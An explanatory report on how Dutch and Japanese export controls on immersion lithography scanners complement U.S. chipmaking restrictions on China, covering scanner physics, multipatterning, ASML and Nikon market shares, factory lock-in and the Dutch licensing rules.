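# Dutch and Japanese export controls on chip lithography machines, and what they add to U.S. restrictions on China

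## Background: lithography machines and the gap left by the U.S. controls

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc that a factory later cuts into chips. No factory can mass-produce advanced chips without one, and the most capable scanners come almost entirely from two companies, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. American firms lead in several other kinds of chipmaking equipment but do not make these scanners.

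In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China to stop Chinese companies from manufacturing advanced chips. The restrictions require exporters to get a licence, which amounts to a ban where the government regularly refuses one. Washington had much less power over scanners shipped from Dutch or Japanese factories, or over Japanese machines that do the same job as American ones. Whether matching Dutch and Japanese controls would make the restrictions wider and longer-lasting therefore depends partly on physics, partly on law and partly on what companies do when a competitor has to leave a market.

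### What a scanner does

A chip consists of many patterned layers. To make a layer, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and the scanner projects light through a mask that carries the pattern. The optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, then the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy (ASML, *Lithography principles*). Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material for the next layer. A modern 7 nm logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank on China's use of older scanners.

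Scanners differ mainly in the light they use, since shorter wavelengths print finer features. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ranked five types. The middle three are named for the gases in their lasers, krypton fluoride (KrF) and argon fluoride (ArF), and together make up deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The table lists the types from oldest to newest. ASML's *Light and lasers* supplies the wavelengths and most of the feature sizes, and Lu's *ASML undaunted by Dutch export controls?* supplies the feature size for dry ArF.

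| Type | Wavelength | In commercial use from | Smallest feature in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-line | 365 nm | by the mid-1980s | 220 nm |
| KrF | 248 nm | late 1980s | 80 nm |
| ArF, dry | 193 nm | late 1990s | 57 nm |
| ArF, immersion | 193 nm | mid-2000s | 38 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | late 2010s | about 12 nm (calculated below) |

Chipmakers still buy new versions of all three DUV types, including the oldest, because they cost less and are simpler to run, and because even the most advanced chips have many coarse layers that do not need a more advanced machine.

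The feature sizes follow from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes for the smallest printable dimension. For a row of parallel lines that dimension is the half-pitch. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so where lines and gaps are equally wide, the half-pitch is the width of one line:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ bundles together everything else about the process, such as the photoresist and the design of the mask, and it has a physical floor of 0.25. Factories can work close to that floor, though not comfortably. With k₁ at 0.3:

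- a dry ArF scanner with an aperture of 0.93 prints a half-pitch of 0.3 × 193 / 0.93, or about 62 nm;
- an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 prints 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm;
- an EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 prints 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm.

Dry and immersion machines use the same laser light, but immersion machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture equals the refractive index of whatever lies in front of the lens, multiplied by the sine of the widest angle at which light comes in. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the index of air is 1, so a dry scanner cannot have an aperture above 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* dates the company's move to immersion to 2003 and puts the aperture of its best DUV machines at 1.35. EUV scanners have a lower aperture, but their wavelength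 is 14 times shorter, which more than compensates. They need mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses because nearly every material absorbs EUV light.

### How an immersion scanner makes 7 nm chips

By this formula, an immersion scanner cannot print the tightest features of the most advanced chips in a single exposure. Process node names such as 16 nm or 7 nm label manufacturing generations and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, so the comparison has to use real dimensions. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the tightest metal pitch on chips made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, as 64 nm at the 16 nm node, 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm. The half-pitches are 32, 20 and 14 nm, all below the minimum of about 36 nm that an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, even at the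 physical floor of k₁.

Chipmakers get round this with multipatterning, which builds one dense layer in several steps. The simplest way is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. In a more elaborate method, the factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film back until it remains only on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, which halves the pitch. Doing this twice quarters the pitch and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning.

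With quadruple patterning, a scanner only has to print a pitch of 160 nm, or a half-pitch of 80 nm, to produce a final pitch of 40 nm. An immersion scanner can do that with a k₁ of 0.56, far above the floor. The 28 nm pitch of a 5 nm chip requires a k₁ of 0.39, which is still quite feasible. TSMC made its first generation of 7 nm chips with immersion scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines and is now developing a 5 nm process.

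More steps, however, create more chances for misalignment, so overlay, the accuracy with which one printed layer lines up with another, matters as much as resolution. Suppose a factory splits a pattern of 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps between two masks. If the second exposure lands 5 nm to one side, each of its lines has a 15 nm gap on one side and a 25 nm gap on the other. The circuit may still work, but unpredictably, and a larger error fuses two lines and ruins the chip. SemiAnalysis describes quadruple patterning as aligning four layers of lithography, which is slightly imprecise because in the self-aligned version, the deposited film sets the line spacing. But that version produces only long parallel lines. The factory needs further exposures to cut them into segments and connect them to the layers above and below, and each cut must hit its own line and miss a neighbour 20 nm away.

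Early DUV scanners, which Nikon introduced in 1988, eventually printed 250 nm features with an overlay of 100 nm. ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion model from 2022, has an overlay of about 1.5 nm. Two immersion scanners with the same laser and aperture but different overlay can differ greatly in how useful they are to a 7 nm factory, which is why governments later wrote overlay figures into their rules.

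Multipatterning is also expensive. The dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. The cost figure presumably refers to wafers, because a 20 percent yield alone would raise the cost of each working chip by far more than half. SMIC can accept these costs, unlike a company that had to compete on price, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere and the government subsidises it. Lithography is also only part of the cost of making a chip. SemiAnalysis calculates that doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class chip raises the cost of the wafer by about 19 percent.

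Withholding EUV machines makes advanced chips more expensive for China but does not stop China from making them. China's 7 nm production depends on immersion scanners.

### The rules of October 2022

The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the agency of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and it took effect in stages from 7 October. It defines advanced chips by three thresholds:

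- logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the wafer;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The rule restricts equipment in two ways. The first is a new entry on the control list, 3B090, which names eleven kinds of equipment that an American exporter needs a licence to send to anyone in China. All eleven deposit thin films of material, for instance by filling narrow holes with tungsten or cobalt without leaving voids, and none is a lithography scanner. CSIS describes them as useful only for advanced chips and says that no foreign substitutes existed.

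The rule also controls the use of a machine. Most equipment in a chip factory works equally well for old and new generations of chips, and the United States did not want to stop China from making older ones. So the rule requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, including ordinary parts, if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese facility that makes chips past the thresholds. If the exporter does not know what the facility makes, the requirement still covers chipmaking equipment and materials. Officials apply a presumption of denial in both cases, but review applications case by case for factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. SMIC's 14 nm plants, for example, could buy neither the listed machines nor general-purpose ones from American firms, while its 28 nm plants lost access only to the listed machines.

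A control on use restricts trade less than a control on machines, but it works only if the buyer uses the machine as declared. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, judged the risk of diversion low because chipmaking machines fill rooms and break easily, the seller's engineers usually install them, and he knew of no precedent in China. Five years later, the American Enterprise Institute considers diversion the system's main weakness, arguing that Chinese firms legally bought immersion scanners for older chips and then upgraded them for 7 nm production. The later account benefits from hindsight. It is also consistent with the formula, since nothing in the optics of an immersion scanner limits it to 28 nm.

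Washington justified the controls mainly by China's military use of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and develop autonomous military systems. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell civilian purchases from military ones. Training and running large AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing, and older chips do the same work at a much higher cost. Khan estimated that chips just outside a 16 nm threshold would be about five times as costly as the 5 nm chips of 2021, and chips just outside a 28 nm threshold about thirteen times as costly. The argument is strongest for such computing-heavy uses, but many weapons run on old chips, which the rule does not restrict.

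### The Dutch halt to EUV exports in 2019

Washington had already found that its power to block scanner sales was limited. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials then looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The rules at the time let them claim authority over a foreign-made product if American components made up more than 25 percent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content did not exceed that threshold.

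That left the United States to rely on persuasion. Defence officials from the two countries met several times, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale, and on 18 July 2019 White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and no EUV scanner has gone to China since. The government never announced a ban, and ASML still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older types. EUV was also easier to restrict because it was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporting an EUV scanner therefore required a licence, which the Dutch government could withhold. Immersion scanners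 were not on that list.

The U.S. rule of October 2022 left the same gap. ASML said it could continue to ship all its non-EUV machines from the Netherlands because there was "limited US technology in our systems". The rule did apply to Americans working for foreign companies, and ASML reportedly told its U.S. staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but it continued to ship the scanners.

### The case for allied controls

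The proposal to close the gap predates the rule. In 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University discussed coordinated American, Dutch and Japanese controls on EUV and immersion scanners in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. The paper estimated that without advanced equipment from the three countries, China's own chipmaking would eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips were at 16 nm and below. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) also concluded that China could reach the state of the art only if the three countries kept selling it the machines.

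Khan turned this into a set of policy options in January 2021. The narrowest was to control lithography alone. The Netherlands would keep EUV machines from China, and both the Netherlands and Japan would also withhold immersion scanners, the only other type capable of mass production at 28 nm and below. Khan liked this option for its precision. Scanners correspond to particular nodes more closely than most other machines do, and a factory that cannot get the scanner for a node has no reason to buy the rest of the production line, so controlling scanners has the same effect as controlling many machines.

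Khan's broadest option also covered the other machines that only the United States and its allies make, for two reasons. First, the United States does not produce the scanners, so controlling lithography alone would put the cost on the Dutch and Japanese while American firms went on selling. Second, China could then put all its subsidies into lithography, whereas controlling all the machines would force it to solve many hard problems at once. Khan wanted controls only where all the producing countries joined in and China could not make the item itself, since otherwise American firms would lose sales to foreign competitors for little gain.

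Two months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, backed the proposal in its final report. It recommended that the three governments align their licensing and presume denial for equipment that can make chips at 16 nm and below. The report's chapter *Technology Protection* singles out EUV and immersion scanners. The Commission considered chips at 16 nm and below the most useful for advanced AI, and it expected the policy to slow Chinese production at 7 and 5 nm and to make existing machines harder to repair or replace. Van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* pointed out that only EUV was restricted at the time.

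When CSIS published its paper in early 2023, the United States had already imposed its own controls and had just reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments. All three governments kept the terms secret. The paper tries to infer them, and in doing so gives the fullest explanation of why the United States needed the two allies. It makes two claims that are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

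One claim is that the allies hold a chokepoint the United States lacks. Lithography is China's most important foreign dependence in chipmaking, Dutch and Japanese firms supply nearly all the machines, and China's own scanner maker was more than fifteen years behind. On this view, allied controls widen the restrictions by cutting off a machine that no American rule had listed. The physics partly supports this. Without immersion scanners, a factory that also lacks EUV must use dry scanners, which makes chipmaking harder.

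Analysts disagree about how much harder it is to make advanced chips without immersion scanners. SemiAnalysis argued that controls covering immersion scanners but not dry ones would leave a large gap, because a dry ArF scanner with quadruple patterning can reach the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm chip at a k₁ of about 0.385, and the best KrF scanner can reach the 64 nm pitch of a 16 nm chip at 0.48. Those calculations are correct, but they establish only that the lines can be printed, not that a factory could maintain overlay and yield across a whole chip. CSIS replied that making advanced chips with such equipment alone, in competitive quantity and quality, would be extremely difficult. The evidence so far favours CSIS, since the known 7 nm production has used immersion machines. A more serious objection to the chokepoint claim is that SMIC already owned more than a hundred DUV scanners when the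 governments were negotiating, and controls on new sales cannot remove them.

The other claim concerns backfilling, in which firms from other countries supply machines to replace the American ones. CSIS estimated that China alone would need decades to replace the equipment the United States had stopped selling, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have it "back up and running in as little as a year or two". Before October 2022, Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to challenge American firms in the product lines the Americans dominated. Entering those lines would have cost billions of dollars in research, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market. Once the American firms had to leave China, a newcomer could have the Chinese market to itself and later use the revenue to compete with the Americans everywhere else. On this claim, allied controls make the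 existing U.S. restrictions last longer, but do not add to the machines that China cannot buy from America.

The incentive is plausible, and officials took it seriously. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, from late 2022, quotes them admitting that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time" if other countries stay out. The American manufacturers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA complained that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands would take their business, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. The figure of a year or two is less well supported. The paper gives no calculation for it, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of these machines as among the most complicated in the world economy, which rivals would need billions to match. The figure is more believable for equipment that Japanese firms already sold in some form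 than for the eleven listed kinds. Only the sales record after 2022 can show how far substitution went.

Neither claim rebuts the view that foreign controls would not hold China back for long. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2021 that export controls would push China to build everything itself within 15 years and that Western suppliers would lose the market for good. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, expected a delay of two to five years. Wennink's company stood to lose sales, and the two estimates differed by about ten years. But both men were describing China replacing foreign technology with its own, which Dutch and Japanese licensing can slow only by withholding machines, parts and know-how. If Chinese firms learn to build a good enough immersion scanner, the allies will lose their chokepoint, however closely the three governments have matched their rules.

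## Why only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners

ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025 at an average price of about $82.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*. Nikon, the only other established maker, sold none in the year to March 2026. A state-backed company in Shanghai has started building immersion scanners, but its target for 2026 is only about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

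### Market shares

Nikon (2026) reports these unit sales, which include refurbished machines:

| Year to March | Immersion | Dry ArF | All scanner types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 45 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 46 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 29 |

Nikon had planned to sell three immersion machines in the year to March 2026. In its *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025), the company postponed those sales to the following year and said it was negotiating over others. Six months later it still forecast only three sales, the number it had postponed, which suggests the negotiations had not produced firm orders.

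A figure of 98.7 percent for ASML's share of the immersion market circulated widely in 2026. Tom's Hardware took it from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A footnote in the forecast cites the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, which used 2024 data from the market research firm TechInsights. The data give Nikon the other 1.3 percent. TechInsights combines financial reports, information from suppliers and its own analysis, according to its *Scanner & Stepper shipments decrease in 2025* (2025), so the decimal point suggests more precision than the method can provide. If ASML shipped about as many machines in 2024 as in 2025, 1.3 percent is fewer than two machines. Nikon counted three in roughly the same period, but its fiscal year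 starts in April and its count includes refurbished units.

van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*, gave ASML roughly 90 percent. That fits the year to March 2024, when Nikon sold 11 machines in a market that it put at a little under a hundred a year. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the change between them comes from Nikon's shrinking sales. By 2026 ASML's share was close to 100 percent.

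Canon, the third established lithography company, has never supplied immersion scanners and does not make EUV machines. 辛 (2026), in *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品 以丰富产品阵容满足半导体制造多样化需求*, a Chinese report on a Canon announcement of 24 November, lists Canon's range as i-line, KrF and dry ArF scanners, plus nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. The new dry ArF model is Canon's first since 2002. It has an aperture of 0.93 and, according to 快科技's *时隔24年重返DUV光刻机市场！佳能新机精度4nm* (2026), an overlay of 4 nm or better. Because of this launch, Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* is out of date in naming ASML and Nikon as the only companies whose ArF machines, dry or immersion, can mass-produce chips. Outside China, they are still the only two for immersion.

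### How ASML overtook Nikon

In 1995 Nikon had about 49 percent of the world market for lithography machines, Canon 29 percent and ASML 16 percent, according to The Fab, an online history of the industry. ASML had started in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and the equipment maker ASM International. It had one product, which Philips no longer wanted to develop alone.

Two decisions changed the order of the scanner makers. The first was ASML's introduction in 2001 of the TWINSCAN, a scanner with two wafer stages, which loses less time between exposures because it measures one wafer while exposing another. The second was to keep the 193 nm laser and put water under the lens, as Burn Lin of TSMC argued for in July 2002. The industry had expected to move to 157 nm light, which required new lens materials and photoresists. Water shortens the wavelength of light by a factor equal to its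 refractive index, 1.44, so 193 nm light becomes about 134 nm, which is shorter than 157 nm.

ASML shipped its first immersion tool, the XT:1250i, in 2004. Nikon's *Immersion and Multiple Patterning* dates the major milestone in the company's programme, the NSR-S609B, to 2006. Nikon followed within about two years, so The Fab's *Market share* exaggerates the difference when it calls immersion ASML's bet and not Nikon's. But chipmakers were choosing machines for their next factories in those years, and ASML had 67 percent of the market by 2009 and more than 80 percent of revenue by 2015.

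Nikon also abandoned EUV, in 2008 according to Tom's Hardware or around 2014 according to The Fab. Chipmakers that wanted EUV machines had to work closely with ASML, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML to keep the development going. Nikon came to depend on one large customer, Intel, which at one time placed 80 percent of Nikon's ArF orders.

### The parts of an immersion scanner

A newcomer has to get every part of the machine right at once, because the parts' errors combine and one mediocre subsystem makes the whole scanner uncompetitive. If the laser, lens, stages, water and sensors each independently misplaced the pattern by 1 nm, the combined error would be the square root of five, or about 2.2 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives an overlay of 1.3 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i (other published figures are nearer 1.5 nm). For the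 total to stay within 1.3 nm, each of the five could contribute only about 0.6 nm.

The two main producers of the laser are Cymer, a U.S. company that ASML bought in 2013, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The laser is hard to make because its light must be very close to a single wavelength. Glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts, and a camera lens compensates by combining several kinds of glass. Few lens materials work at 193 nm, and most lens elements are made of the same highly pure fused silica, so the laser must emit a band of wavelengths well under a thousandth of a nanometre wide. Its pulses must also have nearly constant energy, since a change in dose changes the width of the printed lines. A laboratory can build a laser that meets these requirements for an afternoon, but a factory needs one that meets them day and night.

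ASML's lenses come from Carl Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of the German optics company Zeiss. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the subsidiary, which works exclusively with ASML, so a newcomer cannot order the same lens. Nikon makes its own lenses, and its best immersion lens has the same aperture as ASML's, 1.35. By a common rule in optics, a lens is close to perfect when the light waves leaving it deviate from their ideal shape by less than a fourteenth of a wavelength on average, or 14 nm at the wavelength these scanners use. A scanner lens has to be far better than that, because the remaining errors move lines sideways as well as blurring them. The lens also absorbs some of the laser light during production, which warms it and changes its shape. Nikon uses materials that absorb less heat and corrects the distortion as it develops.

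Even Zeiss, the established supplier, cannot expand quickly. According to James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limited ASML's output of lithography tools. Zeiss opened the first new building of its expansion four years after breaking ground.

ASML and Nikon both design their own wafer stages. The specifications in Nikon's *Lineup* show how fast these must move. Nikon's top immersion scanner, the NSR-S636E, processes 280 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, which leaves 0.13 seconds per exposure. During an exposure, the machine sweeps a strip of light along a field up to 33 mm long while the wafer and the mask move in opposite directions. The wafer must average at least 0.25 metres per second, and the mask about one metre per second because its pattern is four times as large. Real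 speeds are higher, because the stage also has to brake, turn round and make way for the next wafer. It reverses about seven times a second and must stay within about a nanometre of its path while the motors shake and heat the machine. Nikon's position control is part of a platform the company has used since 2008, according to Nikon's *The NSR-S635E immersion scanner realizes ultra-high precision and productivity*.

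Both companies also developed their own water-handling systems. A nozzle around the bottom of the lens feeds in ultra-pure water and sucks it out again, keeping a small puddle under the lens as the wafer moves quickly beneath it. Bubbles in the water scatter light and leave defects in the pattern. Drops left behind on the wafer cool it as they evaporate. One milligram of water needs about 2.4 joules to evaporate. If all of that heat came from a standard 300 mm wafer, the wafer would cool by almost 0.03 °C and shrink enough to move its edge by about 10 nm. In practice the stage supplies part of the heat, but the seal around the puddle still matters as much as the water itself. Makers of dry scanners, such as Canon, have no production experience with these systems.

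Sensors find the marks from earlier layers and map the height of the wafer, and software turns the measurements into corrections. The focus is extremely shallow. At an aperture of 1.35 in water, moving the wafer about 50 nm from the best focus puts the outermost rays a quarter of a wavelength out of step with the central ones, which is a usual limit for a sharp image. Wafers are much less flat than that. Canon designed its newest KrF scanner to handle wafers that warp by up to 0.7 mm, which is 14,000 times the 50 nm, by adjusting the suction that holds them down.

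To make the right corrections, engineers also have to distinguish a wafer that has stretched from a mark that only appears to have moved because an earlier step, such as polishing, damaged it. They can't derive a general method for this from the optics. They learn it from large numbers of production wafers, which a newcomer can't access until a factory buys its machines.

### Why factories stay with one maker

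No two scanners place a pattern in exactly the same way. Each lens distorts the image slightly, each stage makes small position errors, and the printed layer contains both kinds of error. If a similar machine prints the next layer, the two layers share some of these errors, which therefore don't affect how well they line up. A machine from another maker has different errors, so its layers align less well with the existing ones. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) names this as one of Nikon's main obstacles, because Nikon would have to prove that even a better and cheaper machine could align to layers printed by an ASML scanner.

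The published figures do not show whether a Nikon scanner can align layers accurately alongside an ASML machine. Nikon's overlay of 2.1 nm applies between two of its own NSR-S636E scanners. Canon's figure for its new KrF model leaves the same question open, as 王 (2026) explains in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？*. Canon has not disclosed whether the 4 nm overlay is for a single machine or for several working together, and either way it would not necessarily hold alongside an ASML machine. ASML's KrF and immersion scanners also share parts of their design, so a factory that already owns one has less to check when it buys the other.

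Besides affecting alignment, changing scanner makers can require new calculations and sometimes new masks, because chipmakers distort the patterns on their masks to offset the distortions of a particular lens. The factory then has to run test wafers until the results are reliable. If a factory earns $10,000 per wafer on 30,000 wafers a month, losing one percent of its chips to a badly matched scanner costs $3 million a month. A 20 percent discount on an $82.5 million machine saves $16.5 million, which losses at that rate would exceed in less than six months.

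The maker benefits as well, because machines in production generate data that help its engineers improve the next model. The company that sells most of the machines therefore learns fastest, which helps it sell the next ones. A TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, considers this feedback from mass production, together with the supply chain, a greater barrier to copying EUV than the equipment. The same reasoning applies to immersion, but less strongly, because Nikon has about two decades of its own immersion data.

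*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an anonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, argues that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced factories, because whoever controls the lithography specification controls entry to advanced production. It opposes cutting off ASML's sales to China on the grounds that China's own toolmakers would face the same barrier as long as Chinese factories can buy some ASML machines.

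Nikon sold no immersion scanners in a year when ASML shipped more than a hundred, so it has more than price to overcome. It is developing a new immersion platform, due in its 2028 fiscal year, that will be compatible with ASML's installed machines. This plan suggests that sales depend on compatibility with those machines as well as on quality.

Nikon's best immersion scanner may not be as good as ASML's NXT:2100i. It has the same aperture and is nearly as fast, at 280 wafers an hour against 295, but its published overlay error is 2.1 nm against 1.3 nm. That is a large gap at 7 nm, if both companies measure overlay the same way. The specifications also leave out reliability, which buyers care about a great deal. Lock-in has not shut Nikon out entirely. Nikon used to depend on Intel, one of the most advanced chipmakers, which used its ArF scanners in large numbers. It lost part of that business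 when Intel cut its spending, which was unrelated to lock-in.

The next two years will provide a better test of lock-in. Yasuhiro Ohmura, who became Nikon's president in April 2026, told Nikkei that talks with several large chipmakers in the United States and Asia were close to producing purchase orders. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026 and to expand capacity by 30 percent in 2027, but according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026), demand will probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. If chipmakers wait for ASML machines rather than buy from Nikon, lock-in is as strong as the engineer believes.

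### What Dutch and Japanese participation are each worth

A control on immersion scanners would achieve almost nothing without the Netherlands. ASML, which is Dutch, could supply nearly all the scanners China wanted, and a Japanese ban would block only Nikon, which sells a handful a year.

Japan's contribution is less obvious. If the Netherlands stopped sales to China and Japan did not, Nikon would have to replace a very large supplier. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's immersion systems in 2024, when they were stockpiling ahead of tighter rules. At ASML's 2025 rate of shipments, that share would be about 90 machines a year. Nikon sold 11 in its best recent year, about an eighth as many. Nikon reports selling four in the best quarter of that year, July to September 2023, a pace of 16 a year.

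Growing much beyond that would take years. Nikon makes its own lenses, so it would not have to wait for Zeiss, but it would need more lens-making capacity, and Zeiss's building programme gives an idea of how long that takes. Nikon is also short of money. It lost a record 86 billion yen in the year to March 2026, mostly through write-downs in its 3D-printing business, and has been selling assets, including a plant in Yokohama. Even so, Nikon plans to invest 360 billion yen in growth by fiscal 2030, and a large part of that will go to lithography, Ohmura told Jiji Press (*Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business*, 2026). On this evidence, Nikon could probably supply China with 10 to 15 machines a year fairly soon after orders arrived, but could not supply several dozen a year until around 2030.

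Ten machines a year would be a tiny part of ASML's sales, but they would matter to a chipmaker that could get no others. Making 7 nm chips without EUV takes up to 34 patterning steps, according to Tom's Hardware. A Nikon scanner running at half its rated speed on average could expose about 100,000 wafers a month, counting each pass separately, or take about 3,000 wafers through all 34 steps. Eleven scanners could therefore support more than 30,000 wafers a month. The factory would still need the other equipment and an acceptable yield, which Nikon's weaker overlay would make harder to reach. Even at half that output, a year of Nikon's sales at the 2024 level would seriously weaken a policy aimed at advanced chips.

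Lock-in would also protect the Dutch control less than it protects ASML elsewhere. A Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML has to choose between a Nikon scanner and no new scanner, even if an ASML machine would match its existing ones better. In a new plant, it could print all the critical layers on Nikon machines and avoid most of the matching problem.

Nikon would have a strong reason to sell. Selling eleven scanners at 20% below ASML's average price would bring in about $726 million, or 110 billion yen at the exchange rate in Nikon's accounts. The whole division that makes its lithography machines had revenue of 167 billion yen in the year to March 2026. Chinese production lines would also give Nikon the data it now lacks. The backfilling argument is more convincing for immersion scanners than for most American equipment, because Nikon already has a working product.

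In an interview for *'Gone too far'* (Hetzner, 2021), Michiel Hoogeveen, a conservative Dutch member of the European Parliament, supported targeted restrictions on EUV but opposed an American-backed ban on immersion scanners, partly because the Wassenaar list did not cover them and partly because Beijing could already buy them from Nikon. He was right that Nikon was free to sell them, but his objection overstated how many it could supply after a Dutch ban, since it sold four immersion scanners worldwide in the year to March 2023. The objection was stronger politically, because a Dutch government would find it hard to defend a ban that cost ASML billions while a Japanese competitor gained even a small part of the business.

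A matching Japanese control removes that objection, and Japan now has one. Nikon notes in its brochure for the NSR-S636E *ArF Immersion Scanner* that Japanese foreign exchange law controls the machine's export. Japan's participation may therefore matter more for keeping the Dutch control in place than for withholding Japanese scanners. It also gives Tokyo a reason to watch the trade in components, since the immersion machines China is starting to build still depend on some critical Japanese parts.

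## What the American, Dutch and Japanese rules cover

The Netherlands and Japan began requiring licenses to export immersion scanners in 2023, and since September 2024 they have used the same numerical limits as the United States. The rules still differ in which buyers they cover, how officials decide on license applications and what happens after a machine leaves the country.

### The Dutch order and its amendments

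In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch government announced national controls on a few technologies in which Dutch firms lead, including the most advanced immersion scanners. It cited technological change and talks with international partners. ASML had no exact definition of "most advanced" at the time. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company said it took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors, and that it believed less advanced immersion models served makers of older chips well.

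The order took effect on 1 September 2023. Its text, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) (the Staatscourant is the Dutch government gazette), forbids anyone to export listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. A DUV scanner is on the list if it has both

- a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less, and
- an overlay of 1.50 nm or less.

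The list also covers three kinds of deposition machine, pellicles (thin films that keep dust off the mask) for EUV scanners, and the machines that make those pellicles. Exporters also need a licence for specially designed parts and for the software and technology required to develop, produce or use the equipment.

The minister argued that advanced chips can contribute to high-end weapons and weapons of mass destruction, so the government has to know in advance who will use the machines and for what. Officials expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that, and estimated the initial cost to all companies combined at no more than €334,000. That is less than 0.5% of the price of one immersion scanner, so the rule costs exporters very little unless the government refuses a licence.

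The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024) extended the Dutch control list on 7 September 2024 to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The government's stated reason was that these machines, too, can be relevant to making advanced chips. ASML (2024) identified the models as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It called the change technical, because it already needed American licences for both and would now apply to the Dutch government instead. Dutch officials expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. These figures are a poor guide to the number of machines, since Dutch licences have a fixed term and a maximum value, and one licence can presumably cover several scanners.

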